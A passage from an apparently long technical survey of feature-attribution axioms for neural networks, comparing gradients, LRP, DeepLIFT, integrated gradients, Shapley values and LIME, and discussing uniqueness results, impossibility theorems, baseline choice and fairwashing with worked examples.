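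It can even be discontinuous. In the example of the larger of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0), x₁ gets all the credit at (1, 0.99) because it is the larger number along the whole path, while x₂ gets all of it at (0.99, 1), so the survey's entry is wrong for ReLU networks.

The Shapley value avoids this jump. It averages a feature's effect over every order of switching the features from baseline to input. At (1, 0.99), x₁ adds 1 if we switch it first and 0.01 if we switch it second, so it gets 0.505, and x₂ gets 0.495. At (0.99, 1), the two values swap. With a fixed baseline, Shapley values are continuous whenever F is, because they are averages of differences between values of F. But computing them exactly requires running the network on all 2ⁿ combinations of switched features.

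### When completeness is worth having

Completeness is most useful when people treat the score as a quantity. If a model predicts a house price of 400,000 against a baseline of 300,000, attributions that total 60,000 leave 40,000 of the difference unexplained.

Completeness matters less when only the top label counts. Doubling every attribution breaks completeness but doesn't change the ranking of the pixels, and a heatmap scaled to its brightest pixel looks the same. A complete attribution of the winning score can also obscure what decided the label. Suppose x₁ adds 5 to the score of every class and x₂ adds 1 to "cat" alone. The complete attribution for "cat" is 5 and 1, yet only x₂ raises the score of "cat" relative to the other labels. Attributing the difference between two classes' scores would be better.

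Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that completeness conflicts with a property they call weak dependence on inputs. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region it computes w · x + b with fixed w and b. Weak dependence requires the attribution map to depend only on that region's w and b, so every image in a region gets the same map.

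The plain gradient meets this condition, since it equals w throughout the region. Gradient × input does not, because brightening a pixel changes its attribution even if the network applies the same weight to it.

If completeness means that the attributions sum to the change in the score, F = x with a baseline of 0 is enough to show the conflict, because the attribution has to grow with x although w and b stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret's result concerns a looser completeness, which requires only that the change in the score can be computed from the maps and the inputs. The plain gradient satisfies this on a linear model, where multiplying it by the change in the input gives the change in the score.

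The looser version still fails in general. With n features, a region has n weights and one bias, but the map has only n numbers, so it can't also include the bias unless two numbers are combined by interleaving their digits, which would make the heatmap unreadable. For example, suppose two functions equal x at first and then go flat, one at x = 1 and the other at x = 1.5. Both have slope 1 at the baseline 0 and slope 0 at the input 2, so their gradient maps are identical, although one output rises by 1 and the other by 1.5.

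The conflict disappears in linear models and in ReLU networks without biases. In other models, the choice depends on whether the map should show how the network weights each pixel or account for the score.

### The methods compared

In the table, "yes" means that the axiom holds for every network of the kind the method is designed for, so one counterexample is enough for a "no". The entries for gradient-based methods assume that the derivatives exist, and the first LRP row assumes a ReLU network.

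| Method | Sensitivity(a) | Sensitivity(b) | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient × input | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| LRP, basic rule, bias absorbs its share | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | No | No | No | No | No | No |
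| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, fixed baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley values, conditional expectations | Yes, adapted | No | Yes | Yes, adapted | Yes | Yes, adapted |
| LIME | Only with masks | No | Yes, with the same samples | No | Only without a sparsity penalty | No |

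The gradient and gradient × input both preserve symmetry. If swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes F, then F has the same slope in both directions wherever x₁ = x₂. Ancona and colleagues proved that basic LRP agrees with gradient × input on ReLU networks, so the two methods satisfy and fail the same axioms.

**Guided backpropagation and z⁺.** One small network settles most of these entries:

F = x₁ + x₂ + 3·ReLU(x₂) − 3·ReLU(x₂)

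This equals x₁ + x₂, so at (1, 1) the features should get equal credit. Guided backpropagation passes the signal of +3 and blocks the signal of −3, which gives (1, 4). The z⁺ rule gives (0.4, 1.6). Both methods would credit the features equally if the network computed x₁ + x₂ directly, so they also break implementation invariance. Without the x₂ term, the function no longer depends on x₂, but both methods still credit x₂, which violates Sensitivity(b).

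Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule violate linearity because they discard negative values. At x = 1, guided backpropagation gives x an attribution of 1 for ReLU(x), so linearity requires −1 for −ReLU(x), but the method gives 0. For 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the z⁺ rule gives (2, 0), while linearity requires (3, −1). The z⁺ rule also violates completeness when a positive bias is assigned part of the score.

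**DeepLIFT.** The previous network doesn't catch DeepLIFT, because its two extra terms cancel. To test symmetry we can use f and g, the equivalent networks that DeepLIFT treats differently, and build

H = x₁ + x₂ + f(3x₁, x₂) − g(3x₁, x₂)

H also equals x₁ + x₂. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), f contributes (1.5, −0.5) and g contributes (2, −1), so DeepLIFT gives (0.5, 1.5) instead of (1, 1).

**Shapley values** can be computed with a fixed baseline, where an absent feature takes its baseline value, or with conditional expectations, where the prediction is averaged over the data in which the present features have their observed values. Suppose F = x₁, and in the data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. At (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, so with conditional expectations they split the increase equally and each gets 0.25. This violates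 Sensitivity(b), because F does not depend on x₂. With the fixed baseline (0, 0), x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

Three entries in this row are marked "adapted" because the method has no single baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues reformulate the axioms for a distribution of baselines. Completeness then requires the attributions to add up to F(x) minus the average prediction. Sensitivity(a) applies when only one feature varies in the distribution, and symmetry applies only if swapping the two features leaves the distribution unchanged. Conditional Shapley values satisfy all three adapted axioms.

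If LIME samples points near the input, it can miss a change in the output farther away, as it does on the one-ReLU function. Another version randomly switches each feature between its input and baseline values. If only one feature differs from the baseline, an ordinary least-squares fit recovers that feature's effect exactly, so this version satisfies Sensitivity(a).

The switching version can still credit an irrelevant feature. Let F = x₁x₂, with x₃ unused, and suppose the samples are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The linear model that fits all four outputs is x₃, so the unused feature gets all the credit. Using all eight combinations with equal weights fixes this, but the fit still isn't always complete. For x₁x₂x₃, it gives each feature 1/4, a total of 3/4, while the output rises by 1. Linearity fails if a penalty sets small coefficients to zero, because doubling the function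 could push a coefficient above the threshold.

### Where the published comparisons disagree

Sarpong and Commey's matrix uses ticks, circles for conditional results, and blanks. It agrees with the table on guided backpropagation and, for these six axioms, on integrated gradients. They differ most on DeepLIFT. The matrix gives it ticks for Sensitivity(b), linearity and symmetry, and a circle for implementation invariance. These entries can't all be right, because linearity and Sensitivity(b) together imply implementation invariance.

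The survey is also inconsistent about DeepLIFT's implementation invariance. Another of its tables lists it as "yes (Rescale)", while its section on how the axioms relate gives a discrete-gradient method on a ReLU network as an example of one that is complete but not implementation invariant. DeepLIFT fits that description. The appendix justifies the doubtful ticks only with "by construction", which is a valid reason for completeness but not for Sensitivity(b) or symmetry.

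The matrix leaves symmetry blank for plain gradients and gradient × input, and the appendix gives no counterexample. The argument from equal slopes shows that both methods should have a tick.

Other differences arise because the survey groups several methods in one row. Its single row for exact Shapley values has a tick for Sensitivity(b), but the Shapley dummy axiom concerns the value function, which gives the expected prediction for each set of present features. A feature that the network ignores can still affect that expectation through correlation. With a fixed baseline it cannot, so the dummy axiom and Sensitivity(b) agree. The single LRP row has a tick for linearity, which is right for the basic rule but not for z⁺. LIME's tick for Sensitivity(a) fits the version with masks, which is the one the survey defines.

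Hesse and colleagues' supplement uses the one-ReLU function to show that gradients and gradient × input break Sensitivity(a), as the table also shows. The supplement appears to contradict the survey on expected gradients, a method that averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data. The survey marks this method as satisfying all six axioms, but according to the supplement it satisfies only Sensitivity(b).

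The supplement's verdicts apply to an estimate from a single random sample, while the survey's apply to the exact average. A single sample can land where the function is flat, so the estimate fails Sensitivity(a) and completeness. Hesse and colleagues also count it as failing implementation invariance and linearity, because two runs on the same network can differ. If every network uses the same random sample, as is assumed for LIME in the table, both axioms hold, because the estimate is then a gradient at one point multiplied by the change in each feature.

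## Do the axioms single out one method?

Many methods satisfy both Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance. Integrated gradients is one, and occlusion, which gives each feature the change in output when that feature alone returns to its baseline value, is another. Doubling every integrated gradient or reversing its sign would also break neither axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this and use further axioms to argue for integrated gradients. They claim that only a class they call path methods satisfies four axioms, and that within this class only the method using the straight path also satisfies symmetry. Both claims had gaps, which later researchers closed by adding axioms.

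### Path methods

A path method moves the features from baseline to input along a path γ(α), with α running from 0 to 1. It gives each feature the change in output that its own movement causes:

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

The first factor is the derivative of F at the current point on the path, and the second is the speed at which feature i changes. On a straight line that speed is always xᵢ − xᵢ′, which gives integrated gradients. The Itoh–Abe method switches the features one at a time, so its path follows the edges of a box.

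Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show how the path affects the attributions using F = x₁x₂, where both features go from 0 to 1. If we draw the path in a square with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1, the change in output.

| Path | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
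| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Curve x₂ = x₁² | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |

Path methods satisfy implementation invariance because equivalent networks have the same gradients, provided the choice of path doesn't depend on how the network is built. They satisfy completeness for the same reason integrated gradients does.

Sensitivity(a) follows if the path is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction. Features with the same value at both ends of the path then stay constant along it and get zero attribution, so the earlier argument from completeness applies.

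The 2017 paper mentions monotone paths, but its formal definition doesn't require them, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out. Without that requirement, Sensitivity(a) can fail. Let F = x₁x₂ − x₁, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), so that F falls from 0 to −1. Suppose the path goes from the baseline to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). While x₁ changes, x₂ is 1 and F stays at 0, so x₁ receives zero attribution. x₂ receives the entire −1, even though its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

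Completeness also needs a condition on F. The 2017 paper assumes that F is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas object that Cantor's staircase meets this condition but violates completeness. It climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0. They prove completeness for functions that have limited steepness and have derivatives at almost every point of the path. ReLU networks on a bounded range of inputs meet the steepness condition.

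### Are path methods the only ones?

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. They cite a theorem from Eric Friedman's 2004 paper *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* instead of proving this themselves. In cost sharing, a path is a schedule for raising the parties' demands from zero, and each party pays for the cost increases that its own demand causes. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974, which raises all the demands in proportion.

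The axioms tie attributions to derivatives. Suppose F and G have the same derivative with respect to x₁ everywhere. Then F − G doesn't depend on x₁, so Sensitivity(b) requires x₁ to have zero attribution for F − G. By linearity, x₁ must then have the same attribution for F and G. Lundstrom and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for a given input and baseline, a feature's attribution can depend only on the derivative of F with respect to that feature.

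Friedman's theorem says more about the form of the attribution. It states that the allowed methods are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The averages have to be included because averaging two methods that satisfy these axioms gives another one that does. But the theorem makes assumptions that don't hold for neural networks, as Lundstrom and colleagues show:

| | Friedman's cost sharing | Deep networks |
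|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | Never lowers F | Can raise or lower F |
| Smoothness of F | Continuous derivatives | Can have kinks |
| Baseline | Zero | Any input |
| Attributions | Never negative | Positive or negative |

Their counterexample uses the same three-sided path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), but with F = x₁x₂. x₁ gets an attribution of 1 because it moves while x₂ is 1, and x₂ gets −1 because it brings the output back to zero. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no monotone path or average of monotone paths can give a negative attribution here, because raising either feature never lowers x₁x₂ on this square. Friedman's theorem excludes the method only because the theorem assumes that cost shares are never negative.

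The attributions can also become unreasonably large. Lundstrom and colleagues consider paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that go clockwise around the edge of the unit square n times and then follow the diagonal. For the function x₁x₂, each loop adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂. After 100 loops, the attributions are (100.5, −99.5), although the two features play identical roles. The method also satisfies Sensitivity(a) if it uses the loops only when both features have changed, and a straight line otherwise.

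One could reply that a path with loops is still a path. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths of some kind. They also limit the length of the paths, because averaging over longer and longer loops can give infinite attributions.

Affine scale invariance, the axiom that a change of units must not affect the attributions, doesn't single out one method either. Lundstrom and colleagues construct a method that satisfies it and whose path goes once around the square in the other direction before following the diagonal. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), this method gives −2/3 to x₁ and 5/3 to x₂.

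Their solution is an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If F never decreases as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) are averages over monotone paths.

The proof turns the problem into one that Friedman's theorem covers. We first shift and reflect the features so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases. If F is smooth on a bounded range, its slopes are limited, so adding a steep enough linear function, such as 10x₁ + 10x₂, makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and by linearity, we can then subtract the linear function's attributions. The result extends to ReLU networks if the method gives attributions for them and almost none of its paths run along the kinks.

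Non-decreasing positivity is reasonable for input features but less suitable for neurons. The formula for neuron attributions in the section on implementation invariance uses the path that the neurons' activations take as the input moves along a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this path may not be monotone, since a neuron can switch on and then off again. If z₂ rises to 1, z₁ then rises to 1, and z₂ falls back to 0, the attributions for z₁z₂ are again 1 and −1. The negative value is correct because switching z₂ off lowered the output.

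### Does symmetry require a straight path?

The 2017 paper's other uniqueness claim is that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The proof starts with a path that isn't straight and takes every feature from 0 to 1. At some moment on this path, two features must have different values. If x₁ is larger than x₂ at that moment, the two features are equal at the start and end of the whole stretch during which x₁ stays larger. Their shared value is a at the start and b at the end.

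We now build a function that changes only during this stretch:

F = g(x₁) · g(x₂)

Here g(x) is 0 below a, x − a between a and b, and b − a above b. This is Lerma and Lucas's version with a misprint corrected. The function in the original proof has two conflicting values when one feature is below a and the other is above b.

Within the square from (a, a) to (b, b), F is a product, so the attribution of x₁ is again the area under the path. Because x₁ is greater than x₂ between these corners, the path lies below the diagonal and x₁ gets less than half the credit. But the two features are interchangeable in F and have the same baseline and input values, so symmetry requires equal credit, and the path must therefore be the diagonal.

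This proof works only when the features start at the same value and end at the same value. Lerma and Lucas point out that the symmetry axiom permits other paths in all other cases. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, gives a simple example, in which p is the square of the feature's change:

γᵢ(α) = xᵢ′ + (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · αᵖ, with p = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

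Features with equal starting values and equal final values stay equal along the path, so the method preserves symmetry. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5) is curved. For x₁x₂, the method gives attributions of (0.4, 0.1), while integrated gradients gives (0.25, 0.25). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger axiom, which requires that swapping the values of two interchangeable features also swaps their attributions, but it still permits curved paths.

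Lerma and Lucas admit that their counterexample is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line without a justification. One practical justification is to reduce noise in the attributions, which *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) does by adapting the path. It argues that this preserves symmetry as long as symmetric features keep equal values along the whole path. But if the path depends on the network, linearity is no longer guaranteed, because F, G and F + G may each get a different path.

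Affine scale invariance lets us change the units so that any baseline becomes all zeros and any input becomes all ones, provided every feature differs between the two. In these units, the path must therefore be the same for every baseline and input. Symmetry makes that path the diagonal, which is also a straight line in the original units.

### The Shapley value and the minimum

This result applies only to comparisons among methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages over all n! orders of switching n features from baseline to input. With a fixed baseline, it also satisfies affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

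Their example of the difference is F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). We can think of F as the number of brackets a workshop can assemble from x₁ bolts and x₂ nuts, if each bracket needs one bolt and one nut.

Integrated gradients follows the points (α, 3α). The number of bolts is always smaller, so F equals x₁ along the whole path. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the attributions are (1, 0).

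The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over both orders. If we add the bolt first, the output stays at 0, and adding the nuts then raises it to 1. If we add the nuts first, the bolt produces the increase instead. The average is (0.5, 0.5).

Other monotone paths give every split in between. For any c from 0 to 1, raising x₂ to c, then x₁ to 1, and then x₂ to 3 gives (c, 1 − c). All these methods satisfy Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance, so the two axioms don't determine how to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either their own result or the Shapley value's.

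Shrikumar and colleagues, who developed DeepLIFT, used a minimum to argue that both features deserve credit, and designed the RevealCancel rule to provide it (see the section on discrete gradients). In the workshop example, RevealCancel gives (0.5, 0.5), the same as the Shapley value, while the Rescale rule gives (1, 0), the same as integrated gradients.

If the even split is right, it supports the Shapley value as much as it supports RevealCancel, which breaks implementation invariance. But it isn't clear that the even split is right. Losing one of the three nuts would make no difference, while losing the bolt would stop production, which favours (1, 0). But a workshop with no nuts couldn't make a bracket either, which favours sharing the credit.

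A more practical reason to choose integrated gradients is that it takes less computation on large inputs. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and the number of orders in which one can switch them from baseline to input has more than 35,000 digits. One can sample orders, but Sundararajan and colleagues note that each takes 10,000 runs of the network. A hundred orders would take a million runs, compared with 20 to 300 gradient calculations for integrated gradients. They also suspect that some mixtures of input and baseline are so unlike the training data that they distort the attributions. A credit model with ten features, however, has only 1,024 combinations to run, so the amount of computation hardly matters.

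The choice of the Shapley value also leaves a decision to make, because the name covers several methods, as the title of Sundararajan and Najmi's *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2020) indicates. They differ in what they substitute for an absent feature. Take the earlier example of F = x₁ at the input (1, 1), where the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often:

| What replaces an absent feature | x₁ | x₂ |
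|---|---|---|
| Its value in the fixed baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Its value in a baseline drawn from the data | 0.5 | 0 |
| Its likely values, given the features present | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that satisfies certain axioms, but his theorem assumes we already know what each group of players would earn. For a neural network, we first have to decide what the model would predict from each subset of the features, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

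### Axioms that do single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four uniqueness results for integrated gradients, which are the same in the 2023 preprint and in the 2025 journal version:

| Methods considered | Axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies |
|---|---|
| Single monotone paths | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
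| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, Sensitivity(b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, smooth functions only | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The third result needs either non-decreasing positivity or a modified version of symmetric monotonicity to cover ReLU networks.

**Proportionality** applies when the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the features. It requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value, as when investors share a return according to how much money each put in. For F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) at the input (1, 3), the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives (0.25, 0.75), as the axiom requires, but the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5), because neither feature activates the ReLU alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems more sensible for sharing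 costs than for explaining models.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already claimed a uniqueness result based on proportionality. Their proof assumes that a linear method with affine scale invariance always reduces to the difference between two sets of cost shares. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this assumption with a one-feature method that returns the negative of the change in output. It satisfies both axioms but gives negative shares when costs rise. The version in the table adds completeness and non-decreasing positivity, which rule out such methods.

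**Symmetric monotonicity**, which H. Peyton Young used in a 1985 paper on cost sharing, concerns a feature's attribution per unit of change. If the slope of F in one feature is never greater than the slope of G in another, the first feature's attribution per unit must not be greater than the second's. A feature that hasn't changed gets zero.

We can use this axiom to find the attributions for F = x₁²x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of F with respect to x₂ is x₁². The function G = x₁³/3 has the same slope with respect to x₁, so x₂ in F and x₁ in G must get equal attributions per unit of change. Only x₁ affects G, so it gets the whole change of 1/3. Therefore x₂ gets 1/3 in F, and completeness gives x₁ the other 2/3, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2.

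The last result starts from such divisions. It requires that, when the function is a product of powers and the baseline is zero, each feature receive credit in proportion to its exponent. A continuity condition then extends the rule to other smooth functions by requiring that the attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials approach those for the function itself.

Each of the four results depends on a condition that the Shapley value doesn't meet. The first excludes it by considering only single paths, and the others by proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or the division of powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest using these conditions to judge where integrated gradients is the better choice. They think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and cite a result from cost sharing that no method can have every desirable property.

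Their example shows how hard it can be to choose a method. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2), the Shapley value splits the credit equally, which they say seems naive, while integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the credit to x₁. Reducing x₁ by 1% would cut the output by 63%, while reducing x₂ by 1% would cut it by only 1%, so there is a good case for giving x₁ most of the credit. But setting either feature to zero would reduce the output to zero, and by that measure the two features are equally important.

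## Does a method that satisfies the axioms give correct explanations?

Integrated gradients satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and symmetry. But people usually want an explanation so they can answer another question, such as whether a slightly higher income would have raised a credit score. An attribution can satisfy all the axioms without providing that answer.

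### What attributions leave open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, study three uses of attributions. One is describing how a model behaves near a particular input. Another is finding spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray. The third is algorithmic recourse, or telling people what they could change to get a different decision. They prove that for all three, any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing.

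One feature is enough to show the problem. The three models below have a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 | Attribution of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The first two models get the same attribution, but raising x slightly increases the output of one and decreases the output of the other. The first and third models are identical for every x above 1, yet their attributions are 1 and 0. With a single feature, completeness fixes these values, so any other complete method would give the same attributions.

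To extend this to many features, we can add to any model F a function g that depends only on xᵢ, is zero near the input's value of xᵢ, and equals c at the baseline's value. By Sensitivity(b), the other features get zero attribution for g, so by completeness xᵢ gets 0 − c. By linearity, the attribution of xᵢ for F + g is its attribution for F minus c. Since c can be any number, so can the attribution, even though F + g behaves the same as F near the input.

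Suppose a user applies some rule to the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near x. We can construct one model for which the right answer is yes and another for which it is no, and adjust both until all their attributions match. Because the attributions are the same, the user answers yes with the same probability p for both models. The user is therefore right with probability p on the first model and 1 − p on the second, which averages to 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

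The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models. In this construction, the class must include models that agree near the input but differ far from it, and the baseline must lie outside the region where they agree. Neural networks easily meet the first condition. The theorem also requires Sensitivity(b) or a similar axiom. Without it, a method for two features could report the slope at x as the attribution of x₁ and assign the rest of the change in output to x₂. This method would be complete and linear, and would reveal the slope.

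The theorem concerns what users can infer from attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity. Integrated gradients satisfies both, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so we can't tell from it how often the inference fails for networks that people actually train.

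If a method satisfies Sensitivity(b), a nonzero attribution still proves that the model depends on the feature somewhere, though perhaps not near the input. An attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, as the third model shows.

### Testing the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a small increase in x raises the output, we can run each of the three models once more, at x = 2.1. They return 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, compared with 1 at x = 2. This works well for specific questions about a few features, but questions about combinations of thousands of pixels require a very large number of runs. The user also has to decide in advance which changes matter.

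Another response is to restrict the models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the functions a model might be and keeps those that match its prediction at one input. It calls an explanation informative if learning it makes the remaining set less complex, as measured by how well the functions in it can fit random labels. The gradient at one point isn't informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function can have that gradient there and still do almost anything elsewhere. It becomes informative if we know the function has small slopes and little curvature. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones.

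They also suggest extending the explanation, for example by having the developer certify that it holds throughout a region around the input. This is practical because an affected person usually can't inspect the model. They doubt that, without such additions, these explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) gives the same attributions on a linear model as gradient × input, with the change from the baseline used as the input. On smooth models, the curvature limits how much the two sets of attributions can differ, provided that a small change in the model's outputs can cause only a small change in the attributions.

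Integrated gradients doesn't meet that last condition. Consider

F = 0.1 · sin(100(x₁ − x₂))

which never goes above 0.1 or below −0.1. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features stay equal and the slopes are 10 and −10, so the attributions are (10, −10). Adding this function to a model barely changes its outputs but changes its attributions a lot.

A similar bound follows directly from the formula for integrated gradients, because the gradient can't change much along the path if the curvature is small. But Hesse and colleagues measured large differences between gradient × input and integrated gradients on ordinary image networks, which shows that these networks are far from this case. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the axioms are too restrictive, and they keep only linearity. Their bound supports this conclusion for nearly linear models, where most people would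 accept the resulting attributions anyway.

### Networks that agree only on realistic data

Users see only how a network behaves on realistic inputs, and implementation invariance doesn't cover networks that agree only on those. Suppose x₁ and x₂ record whether a patient has a fever and a cough, so that each is always 0 or 1, and compare two single-neuron networks:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ + 99x₂ − 99)

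Both networks output 1 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. When the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the patient with both symptoms attributions of (0.5, 0.5) for the first network and (0.01, 0.99) for the second. The networks differ at fractional inputs such as (0.5, 0.9), where the first outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. No patient has fractional inputs, but the path from the baseline passes through them, and the attributions depend on the slopes there.

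The Shapley value with a fixed baseline uses only the four possible combinations of symptoms, so it gives (0.5, 0.5) for both networks. But if some combinations never occur, it can still give different attributions for networks that agree on every real patient. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are equal for every patient, the attributions are (1, 0) for a network that computes x₁ and (0, 1) for one that computes x₂.

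A stronger axiom, requiring identical attributions for networks that agree on all realistic data, would conflict with sensitivity(b) and completeness. Sensitivity(b) requires x₂ to get zero in the first network and x₁ to get zero in the second. If the attributions must also be identical, both features get zero in both networks, but completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1, the increase in the output.

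A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom. Günther and colleagues cite several demonstrations, including a classifier by Slack and colleagues whose bias LIME and SHAP fail to reveal. The classifier detects the artificial inputs that these methods create and applies a harmless rule to them. Integrated gradients also uses artificial inputs, which are blends of the baseline and the real input, so in principle a network could treat those differently too.

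*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) concludes from its theory and experiments that widely used explanation methods should not be used as proof that decisions are fair. It proposes keeping only the part of an explanation that points in directions in which real data vary. In the example with equal features, the only such direction is (1, 1). Projecting the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) onto it gives (0.5, 0.5) for both networks, so the manipulation no longer works, but each explanation now gives credit to a feature its network doesn't use. Estimating the directions also takes a lot of computation for large photographs.

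Attributions can vary between similar networks without any manipulation. *Signal or noise?* trained networks to classify electrocardiograms, changing only the random seed. All were accurate, but their attribution maps for the same data had an average correlation of only 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where only a few parts of the signal should matter, the correlation was 0.57. The paper cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect similar maps, but the axiom doesn't cover separately trained networks. The variation is still a good reason not to treat one network's map as a finding about the heart.

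*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for correlated features. When equally good models rely on different features, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and the same for every model. The networks that compute x₁ and x₂ are a simple case, since x₁ ranks first for one and x₂ ranks first for the other.

### Changing the baseline

The axioms hold for every baseline, so we can't use them to choose one. Suppose a credit score is F = 3x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 130.

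| Baseline | Income | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income and no debt | 150 | −20 | 130 |
| Average applicant: income 60, debt 15 | −30 | 10 | −20 |

Both attributions change sign when the baseline changes from someone who has nothing to the average applicant. Income goes from counting in the applicant's favour to counting against them, and debt does the reverse. The model is linear, so integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all give these numbers, and both rows satisfy every axiom in the earlier comparison.

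If we can choose any baseline, we can get any attributions we like. For example, to give income an attribution of 0 and debt an attribution of 100, we set the baseline income to 50 and the baseline debt to 60. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the person reporting it also states the baseline. Ideally, they chose that baseline before seeing the result. Sarpong and Commey include such choices in a ten-item checklist for published attributions because, they argue, no method is free of assumptions.

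### Credit for features unrelated to the outcome

We can also read an attribution as a claim about the world. Suppose we want to predict the weight of a parcel's contents from its total weight x₁ and the weight of the empty box x₂. The perfect model is x₁ − x₂. If the weights of the box and its contents are unrelated, x₂ alone doesn't help us predict the weight of the contents, but the model still has to subtract it from the total. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

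For a parcel of 5 kg in a 2 kg box, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (5, −2). *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes integrated gradients, Shapley values, LIME and LRP for giving importance to a variable with no statistical association with the target. But Sensitivity(a) requires a method to give credit to x₂, the weight of the box, when only x₂ differs from the baseline, because the prediction changes.

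The attribution correctly describes the model, but it would mislead a researcher who used it to look for variables associated with a disease. No method can satisfy Sensitivity(a) and also give suppressors zero credit, so anyone looking for such associations has to study the data as well as the model.

### Randomizing the parameters

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't rely on axioms. It replaces a network's trained parameters with random ones, usually starting from the last layer, and measures how much the heatmap changes. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't be explaining what the randomized layers had learned.

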